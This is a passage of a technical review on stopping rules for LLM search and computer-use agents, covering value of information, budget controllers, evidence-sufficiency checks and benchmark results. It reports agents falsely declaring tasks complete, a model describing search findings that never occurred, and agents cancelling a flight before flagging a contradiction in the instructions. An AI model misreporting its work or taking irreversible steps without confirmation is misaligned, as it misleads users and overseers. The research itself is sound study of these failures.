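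The usual rule is to stop only after several poor searches in a row. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes a similar rule from the study of animals, where a forager leaves a patch when a certain time has passed since its last catch. How long to wait depends on how likely a find is. If each search has an independent 20% chance of a decisive find, stopping after two failures ends 64% of runs with nothing. Waiting for five failures reduces this to 33%, and waiting for ten to 11%, but every run with nothing to find then takes ten searches.

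Real searches aren't independent. If five rewordings of one query fail, that is little evidence that a sixth query on a different subject will fail too. A series of failed searches is therefore much better evidence that nothing is there if the agent changes direction before stopping. The controller's "intervene" action makes the agent do this, but it lengthens some runs. The run about Norton took 63 steps instead of 32.

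### Settling on a wrong answer

Beliefs can stop changing because the agent has found the truth, because it keeps reading the same pages, or because all its sources share the same bias. The divergence is close to zero in each case, a limitation Sun and Guo acknowledge. Their agent ended the full run with a wrong answer for 46.9% of the treatments with no effect that it had classified correctly earlier.

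Falling entropy also doesn't show that an agent is approaching the correct answer. *BALAR* (2026) tracked an agent that asks questions about medical cases. As it asked more, the average entropy of its beliefs fell from about 2.0 bits to 1.2, and the probability of its leading answer rose from 0.35 to 0.66. The paper warns that these changes show the beliefs becoming more concentrated, not converging on the correct diagnosis.

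Better timing can fix only some of these errors. With the divergence rule, the medical agent answered 43 of the 140 questions wrongly. Stopping at the best step, chosen in hindsight, would have corrected 11 of them. In the other 32, the agent never had the right answer, so no stopping rule could have helped. An agent that commits early to a wrong candidate has a similar problem, because it searches for and finds more about that candidate, and its beliefs hold steady.

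## Weighing the next search against its cost

Information gain measures, in bits, how much an agent learns from a search, but what it learns is only useful if it improves the final decision. The value of information is the expected size of that improvement. It is in the same units as the reward for a correct answer, so an agent can subtract the cost of searching from it directly, which it can't do with information gain.

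### Results that change beliefs but not the answer

Suppose an agent has to name the author of an article. It gives Ali an 80% chance and Baker 20%, and it earns 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one. It can choose between two searches:

- The first has an even chance of raising Ali's probability to 100% or lowering it to 60%.
- The second has an 80% chance of raising it to 90% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 40%.

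The first search has the larger expected information gain, 0.24 bits compared with 0.15. But the agent will name Ali whatever that search finds, so its overall chance of being right stays at 80% and the search is worth nothing. After the second search, the agent switches to Baker 20% of the time, and Baker then has a 60% chance. This raises the agent's overall chance to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%, so the search is worth 0.04.

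The value of a search also depends on the agent's options. If a wrong name scores −2 and declining to answer scores 0, naming Ali immediately scores 0.4 on average. After the first search, the agent would name Ali at a probability of 100% and decline at 60%, which scores 0.5 on average. The same search now adds 0.1 to the average score.

### Perfect and sample information

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it learned the truth before deciding. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give the standard formula:

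EVPI = Σ p(ω) × max_a u(a, ω) − max_a Σ p(ω) × u(a, ω)

Here ω is a possible truth, p(ω) is its probability, and u(a, ω) is the payoff of decision a if ω is true. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the same comparison for a real search, whose result o may be incomplete or misleading:

EVSI = Σ p(o) × max_a E[u(a, ω) | o] − max_a E[u(a, ω)]

With the original payoffs, the EVPI in the author example is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the EVSI of the second search is 0.04.

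If a single search costs more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the agent should stop, even if it could make several searches. No series of searches can be worth more than knowing the truth, and the first search alone would cost more than that. A search that costs less than the EVPI may still not be worth making. At a cost of 0.05 per search and an EVPI of 0.2, for example, neither of the two available searches is worth making.

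For a question with one right answer, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of a correct answer times the chance that the current answer is wrong. An agent's estimate of it is therefore only as reliable as the agent's confidence. If a correct answer is worth 1, an agent that is 95% sure but right half the time would calculate an EVPI of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and would stop much too early.

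The EVSI is harder to calculate because it requires a forecast of what the search will return. Fletcher and Stevenson use a shortcut for people who screen a ranked list of documents. The reader continues if

ρ × EVPI > c

where ρ is the chance that the next document contains evidence relevant to the decision and c is the cost of reading it. They tested this on 1,000 simulated patent decisions, in which a single earlier document can show that an invention isn't new. With payoffs that demanded strong evidence, the rule read 3.4 documents per case and reached the right decision 89% of the time. A method designed to find a set share of the relevant documents was always right but read 2,148. After reading costs, the first earned 0.225 per case and the second lost 1.898. A fixed limit of 100 documents earned 0.142. The researchers tried no limit below 100, so a cap of five might have done as well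 as their rule.

The shortcut also stops too early in the patent task. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an invalidating document exists and, if one does, a 50% chance that the next document is invalidating. Finding it would change the decision and gain 1. The EVPI is 0.3 and ρ is 0.15, so the shortcut gives the next document a value of 0.045. The true value is 0.15, a 15% chance of gaining 1. The product is too low because it counts the 30% twice, in the EVPI and again in ρ. It is therefore not an upper limit on the EVSI, although Fletcher and Stevenson treat it as one.

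### Weitzman's rule

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a search problem now known as Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and known odds for the prize inside. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best prize found. In Weitzman's solution, reservation values set the order in which to open the boxes, and the prizes found so far determine when to stop (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, *Scores Are Not Decisions*, 2026).

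The reservation value z of a box is the prize in hand at which opening that box would just break even:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the opening cost and X the unknown prize. The searcher opens the box with the highest z first, and stops once the best prize found is at least as large as every remaining z.

Suppose an agent is looking for a cheaper flight, and checking a website costs $1. Site A has a 50% chance of saving $10, and site B has a 20% chance of saving $20. For A, 0.5 × (10 − z) = 1, so z is $8. For B, 0.2 × (20 − z) = 1, so z is $15. The agent should check B first, although A saves more on average. If B offers the $20 saving, the agent stops, because $20 is more than A's z of $8. Otherwise it checks A. This saves $6.20 on average after the cost of checking, compared with $6.00 for starting with A. Starting with A does worse because the agent should still check B even after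 finding the $10 saving.

Under this rule the searcher stops exactly when no remaining box is worth opening by itself, so looking one step ahead is enough. This assumes that the boxes are independent and that only the best prize counts. Comparing prices nearly fits these assumptions, but a BrowseComp question doesn't, because one result often suggests the next query and the answer may require several documents.

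### Searches that are useful only together

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and an agent has a 40% chance of giving one. Finding two missing facts would raise that chance to 90%, but finding only one would leave it at 40%. Each search costs 0.1 and is certain to find its fact. An agent that looks one step ahead sees a cost of 0.1 for no gain, so it stops, even though making both searches would have gained 0.5 for a cost of 0.2. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.6, well above the cost of a search, so comparing the two gives no reason to stop.

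One remedy is to judge several steps together. Fletcher and Stevenson tested this on 68 decisions about whether to adopt a medical test, where the evidence builds up over many studies. Their batch rule estimates the value of the next K documents and, if they are worth reading, reads them all before deciding again. When the payoffs required strong evidence, it earned 0.223 per decision, compared with 0.188 for judging one document at a time. It read almost the same number of documents but got 64 of the 68 decisions right instead of 61.

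Another version averaged the next K documents in the same way but rechecked whether to stop after each one, and it earned only 0.186. The benefit seems to come from committing to the whole batch. When the payoffs made weak evidence sufficient, a fixed limit of 100 documents earned 0.236, more than any of these rules, including the batch rule at 0.196.

### From relevance scores to a stopping point

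Feng and colleagues faced a similar problem in choosing how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. A language model first ranks the available tools by how relevant each seems to the task, and the harness then gives the agent the first k. The payoff for a set of tools A is

U(A) = S(A) − λ × (total cost of A)

where S(A) is 1 if the set contains every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of one unit of cost. Under this payoff, adding one tool helps immediately only if it is the last one missing.

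When tools differ in cost, relevance scores can't determine which ones to include. Suppose each tool contributes separately to the result, and λ is 0.2. If tool X adds 0.6 to the expected value and costs 4, its net value is 0.6 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2. If tool Y adds 0.4 and costs 1, its net value is 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The agent should therefore have only Y, but any score cutoff low enough to include Y also includes X.

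CAM-DF learns where to stop from past tasks whose required tools are known. At each point in the ranking, it compares the payoff for stopping there with the best payoff available further down. Suppose a task needs the first and third tools, every tool costs 1, and λ is 0.12. Stopping after the first tool gives a payoff of −0.12, while continuing to the third gives 0.64, so stopping early loses 0.76. Taking an unnecessary fourth tool loses only 0.12. Training weights each mistake by its loss, so stopping early counts about six times as much as taking the extra tool. Because the comparison covers the whole remaining list, it also accounts for tools that are useful only together.

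The table shows average payoffs on 67 retail customer-service tasks with λ at 0.12.

| Rule | Equal tool costs | Unequal tool costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tools for every task | 0.277 | 0.219 |
| Predict whether the tools so far are enough | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Cutoff on relevance score | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| Cutoff on score divided by cost | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| CAM-DF | 0.400 | 0.331 |
| Best stopping point, chosen in hindsight | 0.513 | 0.450 |

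CAM-DF clearly beat the first two rules, but its lead over the two cutoffs could be due to chance. On 639 office tasks with unequal costs, it clearly beat both cutoffs, though its margin over the better one was small (0.660 compared with 0.644). On 28 airline tasks, the cutoff on score divided by cost did best.

An agent succeeded on 67% of the retail tasks with an average of 4.4 lookup tools, and on 58% with all seven. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that having fewer tools hurt performance. Success did fall sharply when a required tool was missing, from 67% with exactly the required tools to 24% with one of them left out.

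CAM-DF makes its choice before any tool has run, so it can't stop a search that turns out to be fruitless.

### A hand-built score for the next action

After each step, the controller in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses whether the agent will search for a missing fact, decompose the question, or answer. It runs on top of BAVT, the tree search that adapts to the remaining budget. Decomposing also uses a search, but for the fact that links two parts of the question.

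For each action, the controller first calculates a utility:

u = progress + structure − budget penalty

The progress term comes from the model that scores each step in BAVT. The structure term combines signs such as a missing link between facts, repeated searches, or weak support for the current answer. The penalty on searching and decomposing increases with budget pressure, which is

1 − min(share of tool calls left, share of tokens left)

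If an agent with a budget of two calls and 300 tokens has used one call and 180 tokens, it has 50% of its calls and 40% of its tokens left, so the pressure is 0.6.

The controller then scores each action by dividing its utility by a measure of its cost, treating negative utilities as zero. Fixed rules adjust the scores. For example, they can block an answer with too little support or require a minimum amount of searching on a question with several parts. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

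Suppose searching has a utility of 0.6 before the penalty and a cost measure of 1.5, while answering has a utility of 0.3 and a cost measure of 1. With no penalty, searching scores 0.4 and answering scores 0.3, so the agent searches. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the score for searching to 0.2, so the agent answers.

The score that Fang and colleagues call value-of-information is a hand-built estimate. The controller doesn't calculate how likely a search is to change the answer. The researchers set the score's weights themselves and kept them fixed throughout. These include 0.7 for the cost penalty, a bonus of 0.14 for decomposing and a penalty of 0.18 for answering early. They prove that the score is close to an action's true value if each term is close to the true value of what it represents, but their experiments don't test whether the terms are that accurate.

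They tested the controller on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and two similar question sets, with four budgets. A run that exceeded its limit on calls or output tokens counted as a failure. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four question sets. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Budget | BATS | BAVT | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
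| 1 call, 100 tokens | 2.5 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| 2 calls, 200 tokens | 5.8 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| 2 calls, 300 tokens | 52.5 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| 3 calls, 500 tokens | 57.8 | 48.0 | 58.8 |

The controller was better than BAVT at every budget. BATS did very badly with the two smallest budgets, probably because its planning and checking used too many tokens, but it matched the controller with the two largest. Across the three models tested, the controller beat BAVT by an average of 5.3 points. It was also faster in a timing test with Qwen3-32B, at 15 seconds per question compared with 21. These tests involved at most three calls, so they are weak evidence about when to end a search of 20 or 50 steps.

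In Fang and colleagues' test with two calls and 300 tokens, the full controller scored 52.3. Removing the budget penalty lowered the score by 14 points, and removing any other part lowered it by 11 to 13. Each removal brought the controller back to about BAVT's level, so the parts seem to depend on one another. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the penalty, but it can't account for that much by itself.

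After the search ends, a final stage corrects the form of the answer, for instance by changing "3,677" to "3,677 seated" for the capacity of an arena. Corrections like this one help an answer match the benchmark's wording more than they help a user. The stage contributed none of the gain on HotpotQA but 42% of the gain on MuSiQue.

### Learning the value of another search

A program can also learn from past runs how valuable it is to continue. According to Feng and colleagues, Stop-RAG (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) learns whether to continue after each round of retrieval. In *Q-RAG* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2025), a small model estimates the value of retrieving each passage, given the passages already retrieved. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if it ends with every passage needed to answer the question and 0 otherwise. A passage that is useless alone can therefore have a high value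 if it leads to the one that completes the set.

Such a model can stop when the predicted advantage of continuing falls below a threshold. If the predictions were accurate and included the cost of searching, the right threshold would be zero. In practice the predictions contain errors, so a higher threshold saves searches but ends more runs too early.

The threshold has to apply to the difference in value between continuing and stopping. With Q-RAG's reward, the value of another retrieval can be high because the next passage is essential, or because the agent already has everything it needs and will succeed whatever it retrieves. Sorokin and colleagues also studied stopping by a threshold on the model's values, but their results with fixed numbers of passages already show why it matters when the agent stops. In those tests, three models wrote the answers to 1,000 HotpotQA questions.

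| Passages retrieved | Questions with every needed passage | Qwen3-4B correct | Qwen3-14B correct | Qwen3-32B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.2% | 43.9% | 55.6% | 50.4% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 48.1% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 49.3% | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 48.1% | 58.4% | 51.2% |

Stopping after two passages left about 17% of the questions without information they needed. Retrieving five added irrelevant passages but did little harm to accuracy, so the main drawback of stopping late was the cost of the extra retrievals. The third passage raised accuracy by 4.2 points for the 4B model and 0.6 for the 32B model. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a retrieval costs 0.02, the third passage is worth retrieving for the smaller model but not for the larger one. A good stopping rule would do better than any fixed number of passages by retrieving a third only for questions that still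 lacked information.

### Training on shortened runs

Another approach is to train the agent on examples of efficient searching, so that it needs no separate controller. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *WebClipper*, did this with Tongyi DeepResearch, which had some of the longest runs in Liu and Zhu's study. They collected its runs on questions that it answered correctly at least once but in no more than half of its attempts, then removed the redundant steps:

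1. A language model turns the run into a graph that links each action to the information it used and the information it produced.
2. A program finds the shortest chain of actions from the question to the answer, then adds any other actions the answer depended on. It discards the rest.
3. The researchers repeat this three times and use the result only if at least two attempts keep exactly the same actions.
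4. Where removing steps has left a gap, a language model rewrites the agent's next thought so that the run still makes sense.

They then trained the agent further on the shortened runs. The table compares this with training on other data. A tool round is one turn in which the agent uses a tool. The averages cover BrowseComp, GAIA, a second search benchmark and a set of very hard exam questions.

| Further training | BrowseComp accuracy | BrowseComp tool rounds | Average accuracy | Average tool rounds |
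|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 63.7 | 54.1% | 30.6 |
| Complete runs | 46.7% | 63.8 | 56.5% | 32.0 |
| Shortened runs | 42.7% | 56.5 | 54.4% | 25.1 |
| Shortened runs, plus runs with nothing to remove | 46.7% | 60.4 | 56.4% | 28.5 |

Training on complete runs made the agent more accurate but no more efficient. Training only on shortened runs cut tool rounds by 18% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Training on a mixture of both kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and still saved some rounds.

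Simpler methods worked much worse. Instructing the untrained agent to avoid irrelevant and repeated work lowered its BrowseComp accuracy to 37.3% and saved only one round. In another test, a language model deleted the steps it classified as redundant, without building a graph. Training on the remaining steps cut the rounds to 37.1 but lowered accuracy to 22.0%.

Even the careful method removes searches in hindsight, so it can remove one that the agent needed to rule out a wrong candidate. The saving was smallest on BrowseComp, at 11%, and largest on GAIA, at 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the large saving on GAIA partly to puzzles that need reasoning more than searching.

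Training also fixes one balance between accuracy and the cost of searching. Training on the mixture instead of shortened runs alone added 3.4 tool rounds per question and 2 correct answers per 100 questions, or about 170 extra rounds for each additional correct answer. The mixture is worth using only if a correct answer is worth more than that to the developer. If the price of searching changes later, a developer can adjust a threshold in seconds, but a trained agent has to be retrained or replaced with another version.

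## Stopping when the evidence suffices

A check for evidence sufficiency uses only what the agent has already found, whereas a cost-benefit rule needs a forecast of what the next search will find. The evidence is sufficient when it supports an answer to every part of the question or, for a task in an app, when it shows that the agent has met every requirement. The agent stops once the check passes.

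An agent may stop finding new information before it has enough evidence to answer, or keep finding it afterwards. Suppose an agent has to work out which of two films came out first. It finds one release date, and its next four searches return only pages it has already seen. A rule based on novelty would end the run, although the agent still lacks the other date. If it instead has both dates and keeps searching, it may find new reviews, cast lists and box-office figures, so novelty stays high even though it could have answered several searches ago.

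### Listing the facts an answer needs

A model that judges the retrieved text as a whole can miss a gap like the second release date, because the text names both films and contains most of the facts. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, avoid this with a system called CERTIFY, which breaks the question into the facts it requires and the rules that combine them. For the two films, the rule is

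date of film A and date of film B → which film came first

A set of passages C is sufficient if

Q ⊆ Cl(G ∪ facts(C), rules(C))

where Q is what the question asks for, G is what the question already states, and Cl is everything that follows from these facts when the program applies the rules repeatedly. With only one date, the rule can't apply and the answer doesn't follow. CERTIFY then searches for the other date. If it can't find it, it declines to answer and reports which fact is missing.

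To test this, Zhang and Sun paired questions with copies for which the deciding fact had been deleted from the document collection. CERTIFY identified the deleted fact in 87.6% of the copies where the deletion could be traced to one requirement. Answers were correct 80.0% of the time when written from only the passages CERTIFY selected, and 56.7% of the time when written from everything it had retrieved.

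The method's reliability depends on its list of facts and how well it matches passages to them. A common mistake is to accept a date from a page about a different person or film with a similar name. Checking for such mix-ups made the decision to answer or decline 4 to 13 percentage points more accurate on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

### HALT

HALT, short for Hop-Aligned Loop Termination, adds a similar check to an existing search agent without retraining it:

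1. Before the search begins, the system writes a claim for each step of reasoning that the question requires.
2. After each search, a small verifier model compares every claim with the newly retrieved sentences and labels each pair a match, a partial match or no match.
3. The program keeps the best label that each claim has received so far.
4. It ends the search when every claim has a match.

*HALT* tested this on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA, with up to eight searches per question. Each question came with a small pool of paragraphs that included the evidence. The claims came either from the benchmarks' own annotations, which a deployed agent wouldn't have, or from a 3-billion-parameter model that was given only the question. The accuracy figures in the table are for the 3B agent.

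| Question set | Accuracy, full run | Accuracy, annotated claims | Searches saved, 3B agent, annotated claims | Searches saved, 3B agent, generated claims | Searches saved, 7B agent, annotated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30.6% | 29.7% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.4% | 19.9% | 37% | 17% | 6% |
| MuSiQue | 8.3% | 8.6% | 20% | 2% | 7% |

Using generated claims, which is the realistic case, saved less than half as much as using annotated ones. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the full run on all three sets, but this is a weak guarantee on MuSiQue, where two points would be about a quarter of the agent's correct answers.

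The 3B agent used all eight searches on 78 to 88% of questions. A stopping rule could save little with the 7B agent, which almost always stopped by itself. No test covered a model larger than 7B, so the savings for current leading models are unknown.

A simpler alternative is to ask the 3B model after each search whether the evidence is sufficient. This saved more searches than HALT's generated claims on HotpotQA (28%) and MuSiQue (10%), and fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA (13%). On HotpotQA it often stopped too early, and its answers scored 1.9 points lower than HALT's on word overlap with the correct answers. Checking each claim separately therefore helped slightly.

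HALT saves time but uses more tokens, about 5,000 to 8,500 per question, because the verifier has to read every new sentence. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47 seconds to 41 with generated claims and to 31 with annotated ones, since the verifier reads much faster than the agent writes.

When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia instead of a small pool, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 10.9%. HALT ended the search on only 6.4% of questions, down from 67.6% with the small pool, and saved 4% of the searches. Continuing to search is right when the evidence is missing, but it means that HALT does little to limit a failing search. On the few questions where HALT ended the search, accuracy was 39.1%, so a passed check is also a useful sign that an answer is more trustworthy.

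### Making an agent continue

The same check can also detect when an agent stops too early. *HALT*'s 7B agent often stopped while some claims still had no match. The researchers restarted those runs and made the agent continue until the check passed or it had made eight searches. Accuracy on those 511 HotpotQA questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

Most of that gain came from searching more. Making the agent use all eight searches on the same questions gave 31.1%, so stopping when the check passed added only about a point, though it also saved searches. The check was more useful for choosing which runs to extend. Across all the questions, with generated claims, extending only the runs chosen this way raised accuracy by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue.

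Agents trained with reinforcement learning also often stop before they have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark called SeekBench, in which such agents answered too early in 76.5% of runs.

### Completion criteria for research reports

A research report has no single answer, so someone has to decide what a complete one contains. In *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the agents decide this themselves. The system, built at Salesforce, prepares reports for salespeople about to meet a customer. It divides the report into research steps, and the agent responsible for each step writes down that step's completion criteria before searching.

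One example step is to collect projections of Japan's elderly population. The criteria require the number of people aged 65 and over in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, their share of the population, and the growth rate for each decade. The figures must come from three named organisations, and the agent must note any disagreement between them. The agent keeps searching until it meets these requirements. The criteria also exclude regional breakdowns and other age groups, which limits unnecessary searching.

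Choubey and colleagues tested the system on ten customers, scoring each report against a checklist of 124 questions.

| | With criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per question, from 1 to 5 | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Questions answered in usable detail | 82.1% | 73.7% |
| Tool calls | 417 | 288 |
| Minutes | 47 | 43 |

The criteria led to about ten more well-answered questions per report. If the tool calls are also averages per report, each of those questions took about 12 extra calls. The extra calls are probably worthwhile for a sales meeting, especially since the agents work in parallel and the report took only four minutes longer.

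Criteria written in advance can also require information that doesn't exist. For example, a private company may never have published its reporting structure, and an agent that must find it has no reason to stop searching. A system that uses such criteria therefore also needs a step cap, or permission to report the gap and move on.

### Visible proof in apps

In an app, an agent can carry out every step of its plan without achieving what the user wanted. Han and colleagues' desktop agent, VLAA-GUI, guards against this with a Completeness-Aware Planner, which checks the result in two stages. (A separate part of the system, the Loop Breaker, deals with repeated actions.)

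The agent first turns the instruction into a list of conditions that it can see on the screen, and checks them at every step. It may declare the task done only when all of them hold and the screen has stopped changing. A separate model call then reviews the original instruction, the current screen and the recent steps, looking for direct visual evidence of each condition, including confirmation that the agent has completed any required save, export or send. If anything is missing, the agent receives an explanation and continues.

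In one OSWorld task, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation to be red. The agent changed one master slide, which controls the appearance of other slides, and declared the task done. This claim failed the check because the slide number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent looked up instructions, then found and changed a second master slide, but its next claim also failed because it hadn't saved the file. The agent passed the check only after pressing Ctrl+S.

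With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a cap of 100 steps, VLAA-GUI completed 71.67% of the OSWorld tasks with the planner and 68.81% without it, a difference of about ten tasks.

| Model | False claims of completion, without planner | With planner | Share of failures, without planner | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 105 of 361 tasks | 91 | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 102 of 361 tasks | 100 | 91.9% | 86.2% |

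The planner therefore left most false claims uncorrected. One likely reason is that the same model does the work and judges it, so it can misread an instruction the same way twice. Some requirements also have no visible result on the screen, so the agent has to rely on indirect evidence.

The benefit was larger on 154 Windows tasks. Capped at 50 steps, Gemini 3 Flash completed 60.4% of them with the planner and 51.3% without it. Most of the gain came from office tasks, where success rose from 11.6% to 32.6%. But on OSWorld, the planner lowered the same model's success rate at 50 steps.

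### More steps without a better plan

Preventing an early stop helps only if the agent can use the extra steps. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,128 short examples of single interactions, such as filtering a list or filling in a form. Its success rate on single-interaction tasks rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. But on 154 longer WebArena tasks, its success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.3% and the median run shrank from 40 steps to 8, apparently because the agent had learned to stop after one interaction.

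To test whether early stopping caused the failures, Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained another copy on the same examples without the final "done" step. This agent used its whole budget of 40 actions in 96% of runs. Its success rate on the WebArena tasks was 22.5%, not a significant improvement. On 62 tasks from the researchers' own test websites, its success rate was 34.4%, compared with 39.2% for the agent that had learned to stop.

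Part of the problem was that an agent that never finishes can't report its answer. But on the 41 test tasks that needed no answer, the two agents did about equally well, at 39.8% and 41.5%. The extra steps did not lead the agent to the remaining parts of the task.

A planner did raise success, to 36.4% on the WebArena tasks and 58.1% on the test websites. The planner was an untrained copy of the same model that divided the task into single interactions and gave them to the trained agent one at a time. After each interaction, the planner determined what remained to be done, which the agent without a "done" step could not do. *HALT*'s forced searches probably worked for a similar reason, because its agent already broke each question into follow-up questions.

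### When the check is wrong

A false match can end a search before the agent has the evidence. In HALT, the risk grows with every search because the program keeps the best label a claim has received. Suppose the verifier wrongly matches a claim to 1% of irrelevant sentences. If each search returns three irrelevant sentences, eight searches return 24, and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%.

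One of *HALT*'s own tests suggests that such errors matter. The test replaced each question's claims with those of another question, so the check should almost never have passed. It passed 3.4% of the time on 2WikiMultihopQA, but 19.6% on HotpotQA. Keeping the best label also means a later page that contradicts a claim doesn't undo the match.

A check can also make the opposite mistake and reject sufficient evidence. How much this matters depends on what happens when the checker is unsure. The instructions in *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026) let an agent continue only if the checker can name a specific missing fact or document, or write a query that targets the gap. A general request for more detail isn't enough, so the search ends. *Harness-Search* (2026) instead continues by default. When the agent tries to stop, another model tries to write the answer from the evidence, and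 the agent keeps searching unless the evidence fully supports that answer. Stopping by default is better when searches are expensive and the stakes are low, and continuing is better when a wrong answer would do harm.

### When no answer exists

If a question has no answer, a correct check never passes. An agent that can stop only when the check passes will therefore search until it reaches its cap. It also needs to be able to abstain and explain what is missing, as CERTIFY does. Models rarely do this unprompted, and in OverSearchQA, access to search made most of the models tested slightly less likely to abstain.

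Chandradevan and colleagues found that some models abstain much more often when a search tool reports that it has found nothing reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 57% of the unanswerable questions when the message only explained the failure, and on 81% when it also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". Showing the usual results under a low-confidence warning had almost no effect. Search-R1 hardly ever abstained, whatever the message. In 72% of its wrong answers after such a message, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

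Those results assume a tool that always detects when the answer is missing, but real detectors make mistakes. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a language model as the detector. On HotpotQA, it reported a failed search for 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 36% of the answerable ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer, this detector correctly flags 71 and wrongly flags 324. A second detector, which uses the search engine's relevance scores and takes less compute, caught 37% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of answerable questions, or 45 in this example. The more reliably a model acts on reports of a failed search, the more correct answers it loses to false alarms, so the second detector is the safer choice when most questions have answers.

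For agents that change things in the world, abstaining too late can be as bad as not abstaining. *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair a single detail makes it wrong to go ahead with one task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest case, with an average of 28%. In one such task, a file's details gave its version as 2024 but the official register listed 2025, and the agent should have asked before writing a briefing from the file.

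Some of these problems appeared only after the agent started work. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already received the information that should have stopped it but continued anyway, so a better search would not have prevented those failures.

In another task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. A check at the end of the run, like VLAA-GUI's, would come too late. The agent has to confirm that it can complete the whole task before it takes the first step it can't undo.

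## Limits on depth, branching and repetition

An agent can waste most of its steps before there is any result to check, for example by following one chain of links too far or pressing a dead button again and again. Several limits control where an agent spends its steps, not just how many it takes:

- Maximum depth is the number of actions the agent may take along one path before it has to go back.
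- A branching limit is the number of different actions it may try from the same page or screen.
- A repeat limit is the number of times it may take the same action, or see the same screen, without progress.
- A page limit is the number of unsuitable pages in a row it may view before it leaves.
- A limit on steps per app stops one app or website from using up the whole run.

A limit on steps per app could have helped in the *Odysseys* run that Claude Opus 4.6 spent mostly on comparing hotel rates. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit to generate training runs for phone agents. Before each run, a supervising model divides the planned steps among the apps. It adjusts the shares during the run and rolls the run back when the steps show an abnormal pattern. Agents did worse when trained on data generated without the step shares or without the rollback.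 Dividing the steps is easier when generating training runs than on a real task, because the supervisor only has to fill a planned number of steps, while a user's task may need far more steps in one app than expected.

### How depth and branching multiply

Small limits on branching and depth can still allow a very large search. An agent that tries b actions from every state down to depth d reaches b^d end states. With three branches and depth four, there are 81 end states and 120 states in total, not counting the starting page. One more level raises the number of end states to 243. With five branches and depth five, there are 3,125 end states and 3,905 states in total, which would take almost 11 hours at ten seconds each.

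One way to slow this growth is to allow fewer branches at greater depth. *OS-Wizard* (2026), which explores specialised software to collect training data, sets the number of branches at depth d to

max(10 − 3d, 1)

The search follows 10 branches from the first screen, 7 from each screen at the second level, 4 at the third and 1 at each level after that. The early screens get the most branches because they lead to the most functions. This limits the search to at most 10 × 7 × 4 = 280 paths, which continue to depth 16 without branching again. Ten branches at all 16 levels would give ten quadrillion paths.

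A search can also cap the number of states at each level. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) does this for models that reason through a problem in text. With a cap of three, four levels hold at most 12 states instead of 120, and each further level adds at most three.

An agent still needs a total budget, because these limits don't count the actions it takes to return to an earlier state. With an ordinary breadth-first search, which finishes each level before starting the next, *OS-Wizard* replayed 15.7 actions on average to recover a state. When each path continued without branching, the average fell to 2.7.

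### Tree search on websites

An agent that follows a single path may keep building on weak evidence when it should spend its budget on another path, as *TreeSeeker* (2026) argues. Tree search lets the agent go back. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied it to realistic websites as follows:

1. The program takes the most promising state from a list of states it hasn't evaluated yet.
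2. A model looks at the screenshots so far and judges whether the task is complete (1 point), on the way to completion (0.5) or failing (0). The state's score is the average of 20 such judgments.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, or the program has evaluated c states, the search ends and the agent goes to the best state found.
4. Otherwise, if the path is still shorter than d, the agent proposes 20 next actions. The program keeps the b most common ones and adds the states they lead to.

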